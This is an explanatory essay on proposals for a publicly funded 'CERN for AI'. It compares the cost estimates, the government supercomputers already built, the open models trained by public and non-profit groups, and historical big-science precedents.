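OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train GPT-6 Astra, and no university can afford that many. Particle physicists had a similar problem in the early 1950s, when the accelerators they wanted cost more than any European university could afford. Twelve governments solved it by founding CERN in 1954 and sharing the cost. European AI researchers have been asking for a "CERN for AI" for nearly ten years, and others have taken up the idea, but the proposed projects range in cost from about $10 billion to $500 billion.

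### What the proposals would buy

Pierre Baldi's proposal in *The Need for New "AI Telescopes"* comes closest to what academics need. Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, wants governments to build the largest computing centre on Earth and let scientists use it as astronomers use a space telescope. Permanent staff would run it together with thousands of academic laboratories. He argues that intelligence is a subject for science as well as a product, so it would be dangerous to let only companies study the most powerful systems. He rejects cheaper schemes, in which a few elite universities share a $10–100 million cluster, because they would supply at most a tenth of the computing needed and leave out most academic talent.

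Baldi cites the James Webb Space Telescope and CERN's Large Hadron Collider as precedents, and says each cost around $10 billion over its lifetime. That was a generous sum for AI when GPT-4 was the leading model, but at its early 2026 rate, Anthropic spends more than that every year on computing for training, research and internal use. A telescope also stays useful for decades if nobody launches a better one, while AI chips fall behind within a few years.

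The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has worked out a European version in more detail. Its 2024 paper *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, puts the cost at €30–35 billion over three years for one research campus and one to five computing sites. That is €10–12 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's annual rate of spending in early 2026. But Anthropic's spending on computing has been quadrupling each year, so a budget fixed in advance would soon be too small.

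*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) then set out a design for the institution, based more on ARPA, the agency that paid for McCarthy's laboratory, than on CERN. Programme directors with broad freedom would fund promising work at universities and companies, while in-house teams built the large systems. Member governments would keep ultimate control, and two boards of independent experts would advise on whether the work served its mission and on when to scale up or release a model. The first members would be EU countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The goal is trustworthy general-purpose AI, which need not be AGI.

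Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, make a similar case for a wider group of mid-sized economies. The cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people will use it, so each country pays less if more of them join. They projected that the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cluster for it would cost $5.7 billion and $20.6 billion in those years. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because it includes people who left Canada or India for California decades ago.

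The most expensive proposal came after a US export-control directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, and Fable 5 went offline for everybody. In response, Anton Leicht argued in *The Moonshot* (2026) that if leading models matter as much as they seem to and America's allies can't rely on getting them, the allies need one of their own, whatever it costs.

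In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put the cost at about $500 billion over four years. That would pay for something like 3 million Blackwell-class chips and the people to use them. If all those chips could work on one training run, they would repeat the training of Grok 4 in under two days. Under his plan, member governments would hand over the money on day one, with no way to get it back, to a laboratory organised exactly like OpenAI or Anthropic. Each government would deal with the laboratory through a single appointed "czar" who understood the technology. Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, since Britain, Japan and South Korea would probably rather make their own deals with Washington.

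Leicht admits that the $500 billion is an educated guess, and he thinks six months of delay would add at least $100 billion. He expects the project will never happen. For now, he would prefer allies to host data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access to their models. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, would also bargain first, using the coalition's combined leverage in chipmaking machines, memory chips and energy. He would keep the $500 billion laboratory as a fallback.

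| Proposal | Cost | Who would run it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldi | Billions, on the scale of a $10 billion telescope | Permanent staff and thousands of academic labs | Studying the most powerful AI |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | €30–35 billion over three years | Programme directors and in-house teams, under member governments | Trustworthy general-purpose AI |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Tens of billions for infrastructure | A partnership of governments | Independence from the US and China |
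| Leicht | $500 billion over four years | A company-like laboratory | Matching the frontier |

Universities have a smaller role in the more expensive plans. They are central to Baldi's plan, but in Leicht's they are mostly a place to recruit engineers, and he would rather hire from other AI companies.

Demis Hassabis told Cleo Abram, in her interview series Huge Conversations, that in his ideal world the best scientists would have worked together on the last stages of AGI in "a kind of CERN-like effort". They would have made sure they understood each step before taking the next, even if this took one or two decades longer, while people benefited from narrow systems like AlphaFold. Such an effort could go slowly only if the American companies, including Hassabis's own, agreed to slow down too, whereas Leicht's laboratory would have to be as fast as those companies.

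### What governments have already bought

Governments own some very large machines. The table shows how long each would take to complete the training runs of GPT-4 and Grok 4 if it did nothing else and ran at 40% utilisation. The calculation for the last row assumes that the chips are the faster Blackwells.

| Machine | AI chips | GPT-4's run | Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 | 3.5 months | 7 years |
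| JUPITER, Jülich, Germany | 24,000 | 24 days | 20 months |
| Solstice, near Chicago (announced), or one EU gigafactory (planned) | 100,000 | 2 days | 2 months |

Isambard-AI cost the British government £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. JUPITER belongs to the EU's AI Factories, a network of public supercomputers for researchers and start-ups. The EU has set aside €20 billion for a more ambitious scheme, the gigafactories, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*. Abecassis and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the plan was to have five gigafactories by 2027, each with more than 100,000 chips.

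Although Europe could in theory soon train a model the size of Grok 4, access rules make this unlikely. Researchers and companies apply for a limited number of chip-hours, and many projects share each machine. Petropoulos and colleagues consider the AI Factories valuable for start-ups and academics but too small and scattered for a leading model. The European Commission has described the gigafactories as "akin to a CERN for AI". Hoos and Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, object strongly to this comparison in *The European Commission is playing with words*. They attribute CERN's success to features that the gigafactories lack, such as a binding treaty, independence from industry and from any single government, and decades of funding.

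The Commission is also setting up RAISE, a research council for AI in science, which began as a pilot in late 2025 with €107 million. The Centre for Future Generations thinks it could grow into the research half of a CERN for AI. RAISE's funding would have to grow about three-hundredfold to reach the budget in the centre's plan.

The United States has two programmes. The first, the National AI Research Resource, matches academics with computing time contributed by public agencies and companies. It has supported more than 800 projects since January 2024 and now has an operations centre in San Diego, but it still lacked permanent status in September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. The task force that designed it had asked for $2.6 billion over six years. For the second programme, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced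 $100 million in August for up to ten regional computing hubs. NSF will pay for coordination, training and teaching, while states, universities, donors and companies must provide the chips.

The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is much larger. Twenty federal agencies have together committed more than $5 billion to it, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). Burt (2026) reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that its consortium included 142 universities and 157 companies by July. The department and Nvidia have announced Solstice, the machine in the last row of the table, for one of the department's laboratories.

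So the US government may soon have the chips to train a large general model, but Genesis has another purpose. Darío Gil, who leads it, said at an event covered in MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026) that he wants to double the productivity of American research and development within a decade. Genesis has 297 projects on subjects such as fusion, critical minerals and chip design. Researchers log in to its platform and pick a leading AI model from a menu. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the first 278 awards totaled $250 million, or about $0.9 million each. At $2 per chip per hour, the average award would rent about 3% of the computing used to train GPT-4.

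Genesis will therefore help universities make better use of what the company labs sell, and may greatly improve their science, but it won't help them compete with those labs. It could even cost them money. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, notes reports that Gil's office was diverting other research funds to Genesis, which Gil disputes.

### What public and non-profit groups have trained

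Three projects show roughly what researchers can do with public computers or a non-profit's budget. BigScience, a volunteer collaboration organised by the company Hugging Face, trained BLOOM on a French state supercomputer. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, makes the OLMo models. Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre made Apertus. The table includes the latest large OLMo model of 2025. The training compute figures are estimates from the rule *C* ≈ 6*ND*.

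| | BLOOM | Olmo 3 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | July 2022 | November 2025 | September 2025 |
| Parameters | 176 billion | 32 billion | 70 billion |
| Chips | 384 | Up to 1,024 | Up to 4,096 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4 × 10²³ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| People | Over 1,000 volunteers, mostly part-time | Several dozen | About a hundred |
| Compute of a leading company's model | 6 times as much (Google's PaLM) | About 400 times as much (Grok 4) | 80 times as much (Grok 4) |

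BLOOM was the same size as GPT-3 and came out two years later, but it generally did somewhat worse in English, partly because it was trained on 46 languages. It was still impressive work for volunteers with a computing grant worth about €3 million, and it showed that a public supercomputer could train a model of that size.

Apertus used about 16 times as much compute as BLOOM, but it was further behind the companies than BLOOM had been, because they had increased their compute much faster. It roughly matched Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released 14 months earlier, on general tests of language understanding, but was weaker at mathematics and programming. Olmo 3 did better for its size. Ai2 used less than $3 million worth of computing on it, and it performed nearly as well as a model with the same number of parameters that the Chinese company Alibaba had released seven months before. Both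 Apertus and Olmo 3 were far behind GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

These teams had goals besides high scores. Ai2 publishes its data, code and intermediate versions of its models so that others can study how a model learns. The Swiss team left out text from websites whose owners had objected to AI training, even text collected before they objected. A public group that cared only about performance could have done better, but probably not by enough to make up for an eightyfold difference in compute.

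In August 2025 the NSF and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million over five years to build open models for science. That is about $30 million a year, enough for roughly one annual training run the size of GPT-4's if Ai2 had no other costs.

### CERN, the atomic bomb and the genome

Supporters of a public project often point to earlier large science projects. Rescale (2026), a software company with a Genesis award, says officials have compared Genesis with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. The comparison fits AGI better in some respects than in others.

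| | Large Hadron Collider | Manhattan Project | Human Genome Project | A CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Known target?** | Yes: the Higgs boson, or whatever took its place | Mostly: physicists understood fission but had to find a workable design | Yes: about 3 billion letters of DNA | Only for catching up |
| **Private rival?** | No | No, though a feared German one | Celera, from 1998 | Several, with more money |
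| **Pace** | 14 years from approval to first beam | About 3 years | 13 years | Rivals release new models every few months |
| **Why staff stayed** | Nobody else had such a machine | The war | Academic careers | Unclear |

If the aim is AGI, the biggest difference from ordinary big science is that the target is unclear. Physicists could calculate how much energy the collider needed to settle whether the Higgs boson existed, but nobody can calculate how much computing AGI needs, and researchers don't even agree on how to recognise it. A government that commits to one design for ten years may repeat the mistake of Japan's Fifth Generation project. Trying to match a particular existing model by a particular date is much more like ordinary big science, because the researchers have a definite target and know it can be reached.

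The Human Genome Project is the only one of the three that had a private competitor. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter started Celera and promised to finish the genome within three years, for about a tenth of the public project's $3 billion. The public project responded well, moving most of the work to five large centres, bringing its deadlines forward and announcing a draft jointly with Celera in June 2000. But it had an eight-year head start and far more money, and in AI the companies have both of those advantages.

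*Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), by the directors of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls for university centres on several continents that share data, computing and professional engineers. These centres would suit open research and teach students skills they can now learn only in companies. They look less suited to a race, since the public genome laboratories sped up by concentrating the work. Those laboratories also posted their data online within a day, as open science requires, and their competitor Celera used it. An open AI project would help its competitors in the same way.

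CERN's way of keeping people is even harder to copy. It employs about 2,500 staff and hosts more than 10,000 visiting scientists whose own universities pay them. They come because no other laboratory has such a powerful collider. An AI project could attract people this way only if its computers were among the best in the world. Otherwise the strongest researchers would go to companies for better computers as well as higher pay.

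### What it would take to reach the frontier

A public project has some advantages. Governments can share a cost that no single university could afford, and they can publish methods so that outsiders can check them for mistakes. They also don't need to sell a product, so researchers could spend years on continual learning or safety before getting results. Leicht compares his laboratory to an aircraft carrier, which nobody expects to make a profit.

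Money is probably not the decisive obstacle, at least for a coalition of mid-sized countries. The coalition needs only one successful laboratory, so it would not have to match the investment of the big American companies, which Brookings argues no such group could do. Leicht's $500 billion comes to $125 billion a year, less than Meta alone planned to invest in 2026. However, the budget would have to grow as frontier AI development became more expensive, and governments usually set their budgets years ahead.

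Public money could also cover researchers' pay. A thousand researchers at $5 million each would cost $5 billion a year, or 4% of Leicht's budget. It would be much harder to explain to voters why a public employee earns many times as much as a prime minister. This is one reason to set up a separate, company-like laboratory, as Leicht suggests, instead of adding an institute to a university.

Governments can sometimes procure large computers quickly. Britain announced Isambard-AI in 2023 and had the full machine running in under two years, within the 18 to 24 months that Leicht considers realistic for a large data centre. Governments lose more time reaching agreement than in procurement. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for a CERN-like effort in 2024, and the first gigafactory was still only planned at the end of 2025.

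Governments also like to spread the benefits of public spending. Juijn and colleagues calculated in 2024 that, because the EU divided its money among so many sites, it could afford no more than about 5,000 of Nvidia's next superchips for any single public supercomputer. A serious attempt to build artificial general intelligence would need at least 100,000 of the newest chips for one team, and a director who could cancel a favourite project in any member country. It would also need countries that received neither the computers nor the laboratory to keep paying.

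The coalition would also need the United States to tolerate it. Nvidia designs the chips, and Leicht thinks a new laboratory would fall behind without American coding assistants, at least until it had built its own. The United States could withhold both, or persuade a member to leave by offering it a better deal. The coalition could threaten to restrict access to chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML, which no other company can supply. But guywj observes that the Netherlands has had almost no success using ASML as leverage, because the United States can retaliate in defence, trade and finance. A coalition might do better than one small country if its members stayed united.

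These conditions are hard to meet, but they don't conflict. A group of rich countries that met them could probably build a model close to the frontier within several years, and the laboratory could share it with universities. A single European country, or a programme on the present scale of NAIRR, could not. The United States already has the chips, engineers and companies, and could in principle turn a machine like Solstice over to one public team. It has shown little interest in doing so, because it can buy access to the companies' models.

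Hassabis's slower version would need fewer chips, but the companies would have to stop racing. A new laboratory in Europe could not make them stop. The American and Chinese governments might be able to, if each trusted the other to restrain its own companies.
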